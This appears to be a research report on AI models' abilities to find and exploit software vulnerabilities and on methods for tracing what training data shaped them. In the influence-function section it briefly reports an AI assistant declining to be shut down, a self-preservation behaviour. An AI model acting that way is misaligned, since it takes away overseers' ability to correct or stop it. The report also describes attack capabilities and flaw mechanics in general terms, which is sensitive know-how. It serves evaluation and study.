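The UK government's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 and also found it comparable to the Mythos models. Its main tests simulate an attack on a company's network. Opus 5 completed one of them in eight of ten attempts, against six of ten for Mythos 5. On a version with basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. In these simulations, models link common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so the results measure the ability to carry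 out a long attack more than the ability to find a new flaw in source code.

### The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic concludes from OSS-Fuzz that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but weaker at developing exploits. The results are only weak evidence that general training is enough for finding vulnerabilities, and only weak evidence that the best exploitation requires special training.

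The OSS-Fuzz test may no longer distinguish between strong models' ability to find vulnerabilities. The four best models in the table scored between 76.7% and 80.0%. Mythos 5.1, the strongest at exploitation, scored slightly below Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Perhaps the remaining fifth of the programs have no flaw that a model can reach from the given entry point. If so, two models could get the same score even if one were much better at finding flaws in harder software.

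Anthropic draws the same conclusion from a Firefox test in which Opus 5 got at least half credit in 87.2% of trials and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. But the models start that test with crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, so it hardly measures their ability to find vulnerabilities.

The difference in exploitation is better established. The OSS-Fuzz result, 4 top scores against 13, is weak evidence on its own, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. The Firefox gap, 131 against 221, is much larger than chance would normally produce, even allowing for the many trials that start from the same group of crashes. ExploitBench shows a smaller gap in the same direction.

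To attribute this gap to training data, we would need to know whether Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on cyber tasks. Anthropic does not state this in its description of the model's training data or in its introduction to the cyber results in the system card. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data only broadly, as a mixture of public web text, other datasets and text generated by other models. *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary, lists the model's training data, training methods, size and design as undisclosed. So it would be wrong to assume that the two models differ only in that Mythos 5 was trained on cyber tasks and Opus 5 was not.

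The gap may come from something specific to security, though the evidence is indirect. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are about equally good at the programming tasks that Anthropic uses to judge whether a model could automate AI research. Opus 5 did slightly better at speeding up low-level code, clearly better at the harder of two tests of speeding up language-model training, and somewhat worse at writing a compiler (80.9% against 85.3%). If exploitation depended only on general programming ability, Opus 5's exploitation results should have been closer to Mythos 5's.

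But Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview on these skills either. Mythos Preview still wrote 177 full Firefox exploits to Opus 5's 131 and had 12 top scores on OSS-Fuzz to Opus 5's 4. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 completed slightly more steps on average (10.14 against 9.90). If Anthropic's statements about both models are accurate, deliberate cyber training can't explain Mythos Preview's better results on the first two tests.

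One possible explanation is size. In the filtering experiments on biology and medicine, specialised text mattered more to larger models. If the Mythos models are larger than Opus 5, which Anthropic does not disclose, they may have learned more from the same security writing. Another possible explanation is that Mythos Preview's general training accidentally included some security exercises, and Anthropic was more careful to exclude them from Opus 5's. The policy of avoiding cyber tasks in training Opus 5 is stricter than the policy of not explicitly training Mythos Preview on them.

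Anthropic gives June 2026 as Mythos 5.1's knowledge cutoff, and Mozilla had patched the flaws in the Firefox test by April, so the training data could include the fixes or discussions of them. This might have helped the model reach 245 exploits, although a model that knows about a repaired flaw must still do most of the work of exploiting it.

### A model that OpenAI trained to identify vulnerabilities

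By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, was "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities," according to the company's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). The closest model without such training is its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. If direct training made a large difference, it ought to show in a comparison of the two.

Most of the security results below, including those from the security company Irregular, come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The other figures are from the launch announcement.

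| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks (launch announcement) | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular, vulnerability research and exploitation | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular, simulated network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular, evading detection | 52% | 53% |
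| Terminal-Bench 2.0, general command-line work | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 56.4% | 56.8% |

The new model's larger gains were in attacks on simulated networks, which involve planning, passwords and moving between computers as well as finding flaws. Its score fell by three points in Irregular's tests of vulnerability research, although these are closest to what OpenAI says it trained. This small fall means little, because Irregular ran the new model in OpenAI's scaffold and the older ones in its own. In *Model Evaluation*, Irregular says the new model helps people doing security work about as much as GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 do.

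The ten-point gain on capture-the-flag tasks looks more like an effect of vulnerability training, but better use of the command line could account for much of it. These tasks require a lot of command-line work, and the model's score on general command-line tasks rose by 13 points in the same release.

OpenAI reports a different capture-the-flag result in the system card, where the new model only matches GPT-5.2-Codex on professional-level tasks. The card's figures measure whether a model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the announcement's figures are based on. If they are based on one attempt, the two results would be consistent, since the new model could be solving much the same tasks more reliably.

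These results don't show that the direct training failed, because most of the tests may not have measured what it taught. In CVE-Bench, for example, OpenAI withheld the source code and made the model probe each web application from outside, so the test could not have shown whether the model had become better at spotting flaws by reading code. Giving both models unfamiliar source code and counting the real vulnerabilities they found would have been an obvious test, but OpenAI reports no such comparison in its account of the model's security tests. It also doesn't disclose how much vulnerability training the model received, so the amount may have been small.

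OpenAI's earlier models had already improved greatly without this direct training. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that success on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The February announcement must use a different scale, because it gives GPT-5.2-Codex a lower score than 76%, while VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI coding grows teeth* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex was OpenAI's best model on these tasks at its release. Still, a rise of 49 points in three months on one scale is much larger than any difference in the comparison above.

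OpenAI's explanation at the time was similar to Anthropic's. It said in VentureBeat that as its models became more capable in general, they also made jumps in specialised fields such as cybersecurity. It attributed GPT-5.2-Codex's capture-the-flag results to compaction, which condenses earlier work so that the model can continue with a long task. If OpenAI is right, one of the larger influences on these scores had no connection with security data, since compaction helps as much with a long spreadsheet as with tracing an unchecked length through forty functions.

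A fairer test of what security training adds would be to run GPT-5.6-Cyber and its base model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same scaffold on open-ended searches of source code.

### What the developers' statements leave open

All these comparisons depend on what developers count as cyber training, and neither company defines it. Suppose a model is trained to repair a program that crashes on long names, much like `save_name`. This is ordinary bug-fixing, but it also gives the model practice at recognizing a buffer overflow. Anthropic could have excluded every capture-the-flag task from Opus 5's training but kept thousands of repairs like this one, and the system card's statement would still be accurate.

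A model could also gain security knowledge from text written by other models. Anthropic includes such text in the training data of both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. In the smaller experiments with VulnLLM-R and Cyber-Zero, models trained on such text picked up skills from the models that wrote it. A newer model trained on thousands of careful debugging sessions written by a strong model may pick up habits that also help it find vulnerabilities. A developer would have no particular reason to label those sessions as cyber training.

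Testers can't reliably tell from scores alone whether a model was trained specifically for tasks like the ones in the test. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, had this problem when it tested Mythos 5.1 on AI research tasks. The model was markedly better than Opus 5 at one of them, a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought this might be a real advance in ability, but also found it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the training for similar tasks. A sudden improvement in exploiting software vulnerabilities could also have either explanation.

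The companies also ran most of the tests themselves. In many cases this matters less because the results can be checked automatically, for example by seeing whether a program crashes. Other results depend more on judgement. In the ExploitGym test, for example, Anthropic used each model to judge whether its own exploits had used the right vulnerability.

No such checks exist for the statements about training, and both companies have some interest in how people read those statements. A developer may look less responsible for a dangerous skill that emerged without special training than for one it set out to teach. A developer that held back from cyber training can also present itself as careful while selling a model that is nearly as capable. These incentives are not evidence that either company is being untruthful, and OpenAI volunteered that it had trained a model to find vulnerabilities.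 But although the UK AI Security Institute could run Opus 5 to confirm that it was good at attacking simulated networks, doing so gave the institute no way to check what Anthropic had left out of the training.

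## Searching the training data, and tests on flaws the model cannot have seen

When a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can search that data for the words the model produces instead of relying on the developer's statements. This is the simplest form of tracing.

### How OLMoTrace finds a match

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the training data of the OLMo models. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the search covers everything from pretraining to post-training, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading all of it for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index built in advance.

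The index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Suppose the whole training set were the sentence "the code copies the name". The index would have five entries:

```
code copies the name
copies the name
name
the code copies the name
the name
```

To look up "the name overflows", the tool finds that the phrase would go at the end of the list. The longest match must be with a neighbouring entry, and here the only neighbour shares the words "the name". The tool needs one lookup for each starting position in the answer, and doubling the training text adds only about one step to each lookup.

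OLMoTrace then turns these lookups into a list of documents in five steps:

1. It finds the longest word-for-word match from each position in the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. A match can't continue past the end of a sentence or a line.
2. It keeps the most distinctive matches. For each match, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, so long matches and matches with rare words get the lowest products. It keeps the lowest ones, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
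3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each match, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and merges passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that favours documents sharing rare words with the user's question and the model's answer.

In a test on 98 conversations, the answers averaged 458 tokens, so the tool kept about 23 matches per answer. The search took 4.46 seconds on average.

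If an OLMo model wrote that `strcpy` copies the name in `save_name` without checking its length, OLMoTrace would probably highlight part of that sentence and show some C tutorials. It would be less helpful with code, because a match can't cross a line break. A ten-line function copied from the training data would appear as separate one-line matches.

### What a match does and doesn't show

A match shows that the words were in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer, or even as support for it. Thousands of other pages may contain the same phrase, and some of the documents shown are only loosely relevant. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top-ranked documents at 1.82 out of 3 on average, and that of the top five at 1.50.

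Researchers could run the same search on an expert's report about the same flaw, written after the developer had collected the training data, and compare the matches. If the expert's report had as many matches as the model's, the matches would mostly reflect how people usually write about buffer overflows.

Matches may also fall in the less interesting parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference. A vulnerability report might well show the same pattern, with matches in the general remarks about memory errors and none in the sentence that identifies the faulty line.

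The absence of a match is also weak evidence, especially for code. If a model copies `strcpy(buffer, name);` but renames `buffer` to `label`, the line no longer matches, and the fragments that still match appear in many other files. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, measured this effect by taking fragments from known files and replacing some of the repeated words with random characters. They then searched 100,000 snippets for the original, using both OLMoTrace and their own system, HST, which uses a small neural network to pick 100 similar snippets and then compares them in finer detail.

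The score below is 100 if the true source always comes first in the results and 50 if it always comes second.

| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | HST |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 30 tokens | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 120 tokens | 53.4 | 95.4 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

HST's scores come from a mixture of altered and unaltered fragments, which may raise them slightly. But when the chance of replacing each repeated word was raised from 10% to 60%, HST's average score fell by only 4 points, so the mixture can't explain most of the gap.

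A better search engine would solve only part of the problem. Gurioli and colleagues looked only for exact copies and copies with changed names. They left out code that does the same job in a different way, because a model may produce such code by generalizing from many sources, leaving no single original to find. A model that finds a new vulnerability is probably doing something closer to generalizing than to copying. HST also can't establish that a similarity comes from memorization.

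### Guessing what a closed model was trained on

OLMoTrace would work for any model whose operator has the full training data, so Anthropic or OpenAI could run such a search on their own models. Outsiders don't have the data, so some researchers try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text, a method called membership inference.

Tests for whether a text was in the training data rely on a model predicting text it has trained on slightly better than similar new text. One of the simplest, Zlib, divides the model's prediction error by the text's compressed size, so that a repetitive text doesn't seem familiar just because it is easy to predict. Researchers score these tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

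Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 such tests on OLMo 2 models, whose training data is open, so they could check the answers. They matched the two groups of texts for wording, and where possible for date and quality, and rejected outside texts that overlapped too much with the training data. The best tests, including Zlib, reached an average AUC of only 0.68. Averaged over nearly all the tests, the AUC was 0.56 for Python code and 0.59 for Java. Sets of uniform mathematics exercises were much easier to detect, with an AUC of up to 0.90 for the better tests. Sets of security exercises might be easier to detect than ordinary code for the same reason, but Shi and colleagues did not test any.

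Most of these tests take fairly little compute, so one that uses more might do better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to find out. For each text, they compared models that had trained on it with models that had not, and used the difference to judge whether the model under test had trained on it. When models went through their training data once, as is usual, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When they trained a small model twice on half the data, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Such a test might therefore detect a write-up that a developer repeated many times in the training data, but probably not one page among billions.

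*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for the poor results. A model trained only once on each text in a huge dataset may retain little trace of any single text, and texts inside and outside the dataset often overlap. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also points out that a text outside the training data may share long passages with texts inside it. This is common in code, as the copies in the labelled vulnerability datasets showed. If a model was trained on fifty near-copies of a function but not on the exact version being tested, it would be correct but misleading to say that the function was not in the training data.

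Some earlier tests seemed to work much better because researchers had compared older texts, which the model could have trained on, with texts written after its training. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found that one test scored close to 0.7 on Wikipedia articles divided this way, but close to 0.5 when both groups came from the same mixture of articles, so the test had mostly been detecting the age of the text. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) examined six datasets assembled after the models were trained. In all six, a simple classifier that only counted words, without using the model, found strong differences between the two groups.

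Mismatched texts can also lower the score. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching their two groups of texts, one test's AUC changed by 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised one test's score by 0.29 and lowered the Zlib test's by 0.31. Anyone who used these tests to accuse a developer of training on exploit code would need a very closely matched set of exploit code that the developer had certainly not used.

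Pooling the evidence from many texts can help. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) combined paragraph-level signals and reported success on whole documents and collections. This is statistically expected. If a test has an AUC of 0.58 on single texts, and its errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, averaging over 100 texts would give an AUC of about 0.98. An outsider might therefore be able to tell whether a model trained on a large archive of capture-the-flag write-ups, even if they couldn't tell for any single write-up. But pooling amplifies the effect of a mismatch between the two groups just as much. Most of these tests also need the probability the model gives each token, which companies often don't provide.

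### Separating recall from skill

Even without access to the training data, researchers can try to design tests that a model can't pass by remembering the answer. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, is a problem in security because so many solutions are public. Carlini and colleagues saw this when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux vulnerabilities, and in a few cases the model referred to published walkthroughs of the exploit.

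Changing a task's answer only partly prevents a model from relying on memory. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) built 430 tasks from public vulnerabilities and security exercises, including 135 from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits. In many of the tasks, a successful exploit has to retrieve a secret, which the researchers generate at random in almost every case. A model can't have memorized a random secret, but it could still remember the method from a public exploit.

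A stricter test uses vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training cutoff. If a model does much better on older vulnerabilities than on newer ones, it may be remembering some of the older ones. But the newer ones may simply be harder. Researchers could check by running an older model whose cutoff comes before both groups. If that model also does better on the older vulnerabilities, they are probably easier. Researchers would also need the date of each fix, because a fix commit can appear in a public repository before anyone publishes a CVE entry.

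Another option is to alter familiar code. In *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) renamed the variables and functions in five public exercises on exploiting vulnerable programs, using labels such as `var1` and `function1`. In the earlier example, this would turn `save_name` into `function1` and `buffer` into `var1`, but the overflow would remain. They gave the original and renamed programs to five models, including GPT-4o, and counted the mistakes that kept each exploit from working. All five models did worse on the renamed programs. Some may have produced working exploits for two of the original programs, but none succeeded on the renamed ones.

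These models are far behind those of 2026, and the test measures writing exploits rather than finding vulnerabilities. Its design is still useful, but Jin and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for the result. The models may have trained on the exercises, or they may have relied on names to understand the code. A person would also find `function1` harder to follow than `save_name`.

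A control test on newly written exercises could separate the two explanations. Suppose a model solves 80% of the public exercises, and 50% after the names change. On the new exercises it solves 60%, and again 50% after the names change. The model can't have seen the new exercises, so its 10-point drop there would come from the unhelpful names. Recall would then account for roughly 20 of the 30 points it lost on the public ones.

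A model might still recognise a program after its names are changed, because the structure is the same. Researchers can also rearrange the code or repair the flaw. A model that reports the original vulnerability in a repaired program has either memorised it or failed to analyse the code carefully. PrimeVul's paired test works on the same principle.

### What a zero-day rules out

Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days because a model tested on known vulnerabilities may remember them from its training data. They argue that if a model finds a flaw nobody knew about, it can't have remembered the flaw and must have discovered it.

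This is a strong argument that the model did not recall that particular flaw. The main exception is a bug that someone described without realising it was a security problem, perhaps in a crash report that nobody answered. The report could be in the training data even though the maintainers believe the vulnerability is new. The model's developer could look for such cases by searching the training data for the names of the affected files and functions.

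One of Anthropic's own examples shows how much a model could still have learned from other flaws. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in the operating system OpenBSD. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can report which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked that the end of a reported range was reasonable but did not check the start. This was usually harmless by itself, but a report that closed the only gap while also opening a new one would make the system write to a list entry that no longer existed, and crash.

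That should have been impossible, because the start of the range would have to be both below the gap and above every byte reported so far. But OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting one 32-bit number from another, which gives the wrong answer when the numbers are about two billion apart. An attacker could make both conditions appear true by choosing a start that far away.

Nobody had published this combination, but programmers have long known that subtraction can overflow in this way, and checking only one end of a range is a common mistake. The same Anthropic post describes another case of that mistake in a Linux component that stores sets of network addresses. The code rounded an address down and then rechecked the upper limit but not the lower one. Developers fixed that flaw after an automated tool found it in 2024. Training on the fix would have given a model an example of a similar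 mistake, but it is not known whether Mythos Preview trained on it or whether that helped.

OpenBSD's source code is public too, so the model may have trained on the flawed code itself, without any sign that it was flawed. Carlini and colleagues attribute the success of language models partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" and note that most human experts also reuse known types of vulnerability.

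An earlier fix can be even closer than this, because programmers copy code between projects and may fix a mistake in one copy but not in the others. A model trained on the fix could recognise the same mistake in an unrepaired copy. That mistake would rightly count as a zero-day in the second project, but to find it the model would have needed little more than to remember the fix and recognise the same code with different names.

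To measure how much this matters, the developer could take vulnerabilities that other people reported after the model's cutoff and search the training data for the earlier fix most similar to each one, using a method that can match code even when names have changed. If the model found 70% of the flaws with a close match in the data and only 20% of the others, earlier fixes would look important, provided the two groups were equally difficult. The test needs flaws that other people found because a list of the model's own discoveries leaves out everything it missed.

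### Forescout's new and known flaws

Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes a November 2026 study by the security company Forescout. The company built a tool around Anthropic's generally available Claude models and used it on ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over networks. The tool reported 312 distinct suspected flaws, and testing and review confirmed 99 of them. Of these, 66 were previously unknown. The other 33 were among 82 known vulnerabilities that the researchers used for comparison, so the tool missed 49 known ones.

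If the models had mainly been remembering published vulnerabilities, they should have done well on the known ones. The 40% rediscovery rate suggests that a public description of a flaw is often not enough for a model to find it again, at least if the descriptions were in the training data. Nobody knows how many unknown flaws the ten stacks contained, so the 66 that the tool found could be most of them or only a few. The results therefore don't show that it was better at finding new flaws than old ones.

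The 66 discoveries also drew on knowledge of earlier flaws. Before a Claude model examined any code, scanners searched it for suspicious patterns using 32 rules that Forescout's researchers had written with the help of records from earlier investigations. One kind of rule was meant to catch code that copies more data than a buffer can hold, the mistake in `save_name`. Seven of the ten stacks had also been studied before. So people already knew which mistakes were common in this kind of software and built that knowledge directly into the tool. A search of Claude's training data would not find the rules, even if they contributed a great deal to the result.

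Anthropic's search of OpenBSD used no such rules. Carlini and colleagues had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain a vulnerability, then gave it the source code and a short request to find one. The OpenBSD discovery is therefore better evidence of what a model can do with its own training, although it comes from a different and probably stronger model.

The scanning rules also make the 49 missed flaws hard to interpret. If no rule flagged the relevant code, the model may never have examined it closely, and the miss would not be evidence about its memory or skill. Forescout could test whether the model can spot these flaws by giving it the code around each one without saying what was wrong. Rerunning the whole tool without the 32 rules would show how many of the 66 new flaws the models could still find.

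## Calculating how much each training document mattered

A word search can find documents that resemble a model's answer, but it can't show whether those documents changed the model. To measure one document's effect exactly, researchers can use leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without that document and comparing the two versions. To test a web page about `strcpy`, they could show both versions the function `save_name` and compare the probability each assigns to a correct description of the overflow.

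Testing each document with its own training run is impractical for a whole pretraining set. Chang and colleagues pretrained on 365 million passages, so testing every passage would take 365 million more runs. Two runs on the same data also usually start from different random values and take the documents in a different order, and the resulting difference would probably be larger than the effect of one page. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes how to avoid this second problem by fixing the starting values and the order, so that only the data varies.

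Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a document without any retraining.

### The influence formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions, a method from statistics, to modern machine learning. They consider giving a document slightly more or less weight during training, rather than deleting it, and work out how the finished model would change.

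Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ trains on $n$ documents. The loss $L(z)$ measures how badly the model predicts document $z$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average loss. At the minimum, the slopes of the documents' losses add up to zero, so no small change to $\theta$ would lower the average.

Now give one document $z$ a little extra weight, $\epsilon$. The lowest point moves, and the parameters shift by a small amount $\Delta\theta$ until the slopes cancel again:

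$$H\,\Delta\theta + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z) \approx 0$$

The first term is the slope that the original training data acquires when the parameters shift, and the second is the slope from the extra weight on $z$. Solving for the shift gives $\Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Each document has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$. Multiplying the shift by the slope of the loss on a query $q$ gives the change in that loss:

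$$L_{\text{without } z}(q) - L(q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $q$ is the query, the answer that researchers want to trace. It could be `save_name` followed by a correct description of its flaw. The loss $L(q)$ is low when the model gives that description a high probability.
- $\nabla L(q)$ is the query's gradient, a list with one number per parameter. Each number measures how fast the loss on the query would rise if that parameter increased slightly.
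- $\nabla L(z)$ is the same kind of list for the document.
- $H$, the Hessian, is a square table of numbers describing how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move.
- $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of that table. It reduces the effect of parameter changes that would sharply raise the loss on the training data, and increases the effect of changes that would barely raise it.
- $\top$ means transposed. It turns the first list on its side so that the multiplication produces a single number.

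A positive result means the model would do worse on the query without the document. Koh and Liang calculate $H^{-1}\nabla L(q)$ once per query and multiply it by each document's gradient, which takes far less computation than retraining for each document.

### Removing one number from an average

The formula is easy to check on a model with a single parameter. Suppose the model always predicts the same number, $\theta$, its training data are 1, 2 and 6, and its loss on each example $z$ is half the squared error, $(\theta - z)^2/2$. The training loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean, 3. If the query's target is 5, the loss on the query is $(3-5)^2/2 = 2$.

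Without the 6, the mean falls to 1.5 and the loss on the query becomes $(1.5-5)^2/2 = 6.125$. Removing the 6 therefore raises the loss by 4.125.

To use the formula, we need the slopes at the original prediction of 3. The slope is $3-5=-2$ for the query and $3-6=-3$ for the 6. The Hessian is 1, because the slope of a half squared error rises by 1 whenever the prediction rises by 1. The predicted change is

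$$\frac{1}{3}\times(-2)\times 1\times(-3) = 2$$

The prediction has the right sign but is less than half the true value. The formula gives a fall of 1 in the mean, but the mean falls by 1.5. Removing the 6 leaves only two numbers, so each has a greater effect on the mean, and the formula leaves this out. That accounts for 1 of the missing 2.125. The other 1.125 is missing because the formula treats the query's loss as a straight line, although the loss gets steeper as the mean moves away from 5.

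Both errors shrink quickly as the dataset grows. The table shows this for training data with more copies of each number, from which we still remove a single 6.

| Training data | $n$ | Actual rise in loss | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each of 1, 2 and 6 | 3 | 4.125 | 2 |
| Ten of each | 30 | 0.2122 | 0.2 |
| A hundred of each | 300 | 0.02012 | 0.02 |

With 300 numbers, removing one 6 moves the mean only from 3 to about 2.99. The loss curve is almost straight over such a short distance, and each of the remaining 299 numbers has almost the same weight in the mean as before.

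However, the formula is still inaccurate on the large dataset if we remove all hundred 6s. It gives each one a score of 0.02, which adds up to 2, while the true change is again 4.125. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* warns that adding up document scores does not give the effect of a group. This matters because a developer is more likely to ask about all fix commits than about one.

Koh and Liang derived the formula for models whose training loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point that training reaches. The average meets these conditions, but a neural network does not. To test the formula, they retrained models on images of handwritten digits and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. For a simple model that meets the conditions, the two matched closely for the 500 images with the largest predicted effects. They found the estimates still useful for a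 small neural network.

### Making the calculation fit a language model

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it has about 49 quintillion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to estimate influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters.

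EK-FAC ignores interactions between the model's layers, so each layer has its own smaller table. It approximates that table using two much smaller ones, which describe the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the layer's table would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller ones would have a million each. Another million numbers correct some of the approximation error. Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention layers, which relate words in different parts of a text.

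The researchers still had to calculate a gradient for every document, so they searched only part of the pretraining data, usually at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens. They found that most answers drew on a great many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. A score of 0.1 means that adding another copy of a passage would raise the probability of the whole answer by about a tenth, and few passages scored above that.

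The kind of passage with the most influence also changed with the size of the model. When an AI assistant declined to be shut down, the passages that most influenced the 810-million-parameter model shared words with its answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about unrelated subjects. The passage that most influenced the largest model came from a story in which a spaceship's computer talks to a crew that is about to leave. If this holds for code, searching for matching words would miss more of the influential documents for larger models than for smaller ones.

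*TRAK* (2023) describes a different shortcut, which is to compress each gradient by multiplying it by a random table of numbers. This turns a very long list of numbers into a much shorter one while roughly preserving how similar the gradients are to each other. But *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows, under simplifying assumptions, that if the compressed lists are too short, the scores of influential examples shrink more than those of unrelated ones, so TRAK may fail to tell them apart.

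Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar, a method that combines compression with a curvature correction, and used it to search the entire pretraining set of an 8-billion-parameter model. They reduced each gradient to 65,536 numbers and rescaled it so that long documents with large gradients would not dominate the results. For 51.5% of the facts they tested, at least one of the ten top-ranked passages stated the fact. One extra training step on a top-ranked passage raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for passages from a keyword search.

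The index of compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens of text. At the same rate, an index for Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would need about 3,200 terabytes. A large company could store that much, but most outside researchers couldn't afford to.

### The most capable methods of 2025 and 2026

*LoRIF* (2026) uses a larger model, Apertus-70B, with 70 billion parameters, but its search on that model covered only 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, about a hundredth of the number of passages TrackStar searched. *LoRIF* saves space by storing each compressed gradient as two short lists whose product approximates the original table. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which uses a version of this method to trace losses of safe behaviour to training data, stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

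Other methods use less computation by avoiding the full calculation. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small model to imitate the influence rankings of a larger one, and processes examples 18 times faster than the fastest comparable method. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts copies of the model to make an answer more likely or less likely, then ranks training documents by how much each document's loss differs between the copies.

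*MAGIC* (2025) gives the results that agree best with actual retraining. It works backwards through the whole training run to calculate exactly how a small change in each document's weight would have affected the result, rather than approximating the curvature at the end of training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that MAGIC's predictions match the effects of removing data almost perfectly, and that one calculation per query is enough to make predictions for any set of removed documents.

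*MathaMAGICal* finds that these predictions are valid only with suitable training settings, because the calculation relies on training responding smoothly to small changes in the data. MAGIC predicts the result of one particular training run, with fixed starting values and data order. Although it calculates the slope exactly, it still assumes that the effect grows in a straight line as a document's weight changes, so it is most useful for predicting the effect of small removals. In the example above, it would also give 2 for removing all the 6s.

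### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare the documents that influenced factual answers with those that influenced mathematical reasoning. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and the same pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. For the mathematical questions, both models calculated the slope between two points, the smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one also solved linear equations.

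Scoring the whole pretraining set for one question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining itself. Ruis and colleagues therefore scored a sample of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for all 80 questions together.

Among the 500 most influential documents, the researchers found the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Some answers were in the sample but ranked lower. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps in documents below the top 500.

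The documents that ranked highly for mathematics often showed how to solve the same kind of problem. One was a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line, including its slope. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematics, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with slope questions that used different numbers. Ruis and colleagues found such correlations for most of the mathematical tasks, but rarely between factual questions. Similar wording can't explain all of the correlation, because similar-looking questions that required no reasoning mostly showed none. The layout of the worked steps explained some of it.

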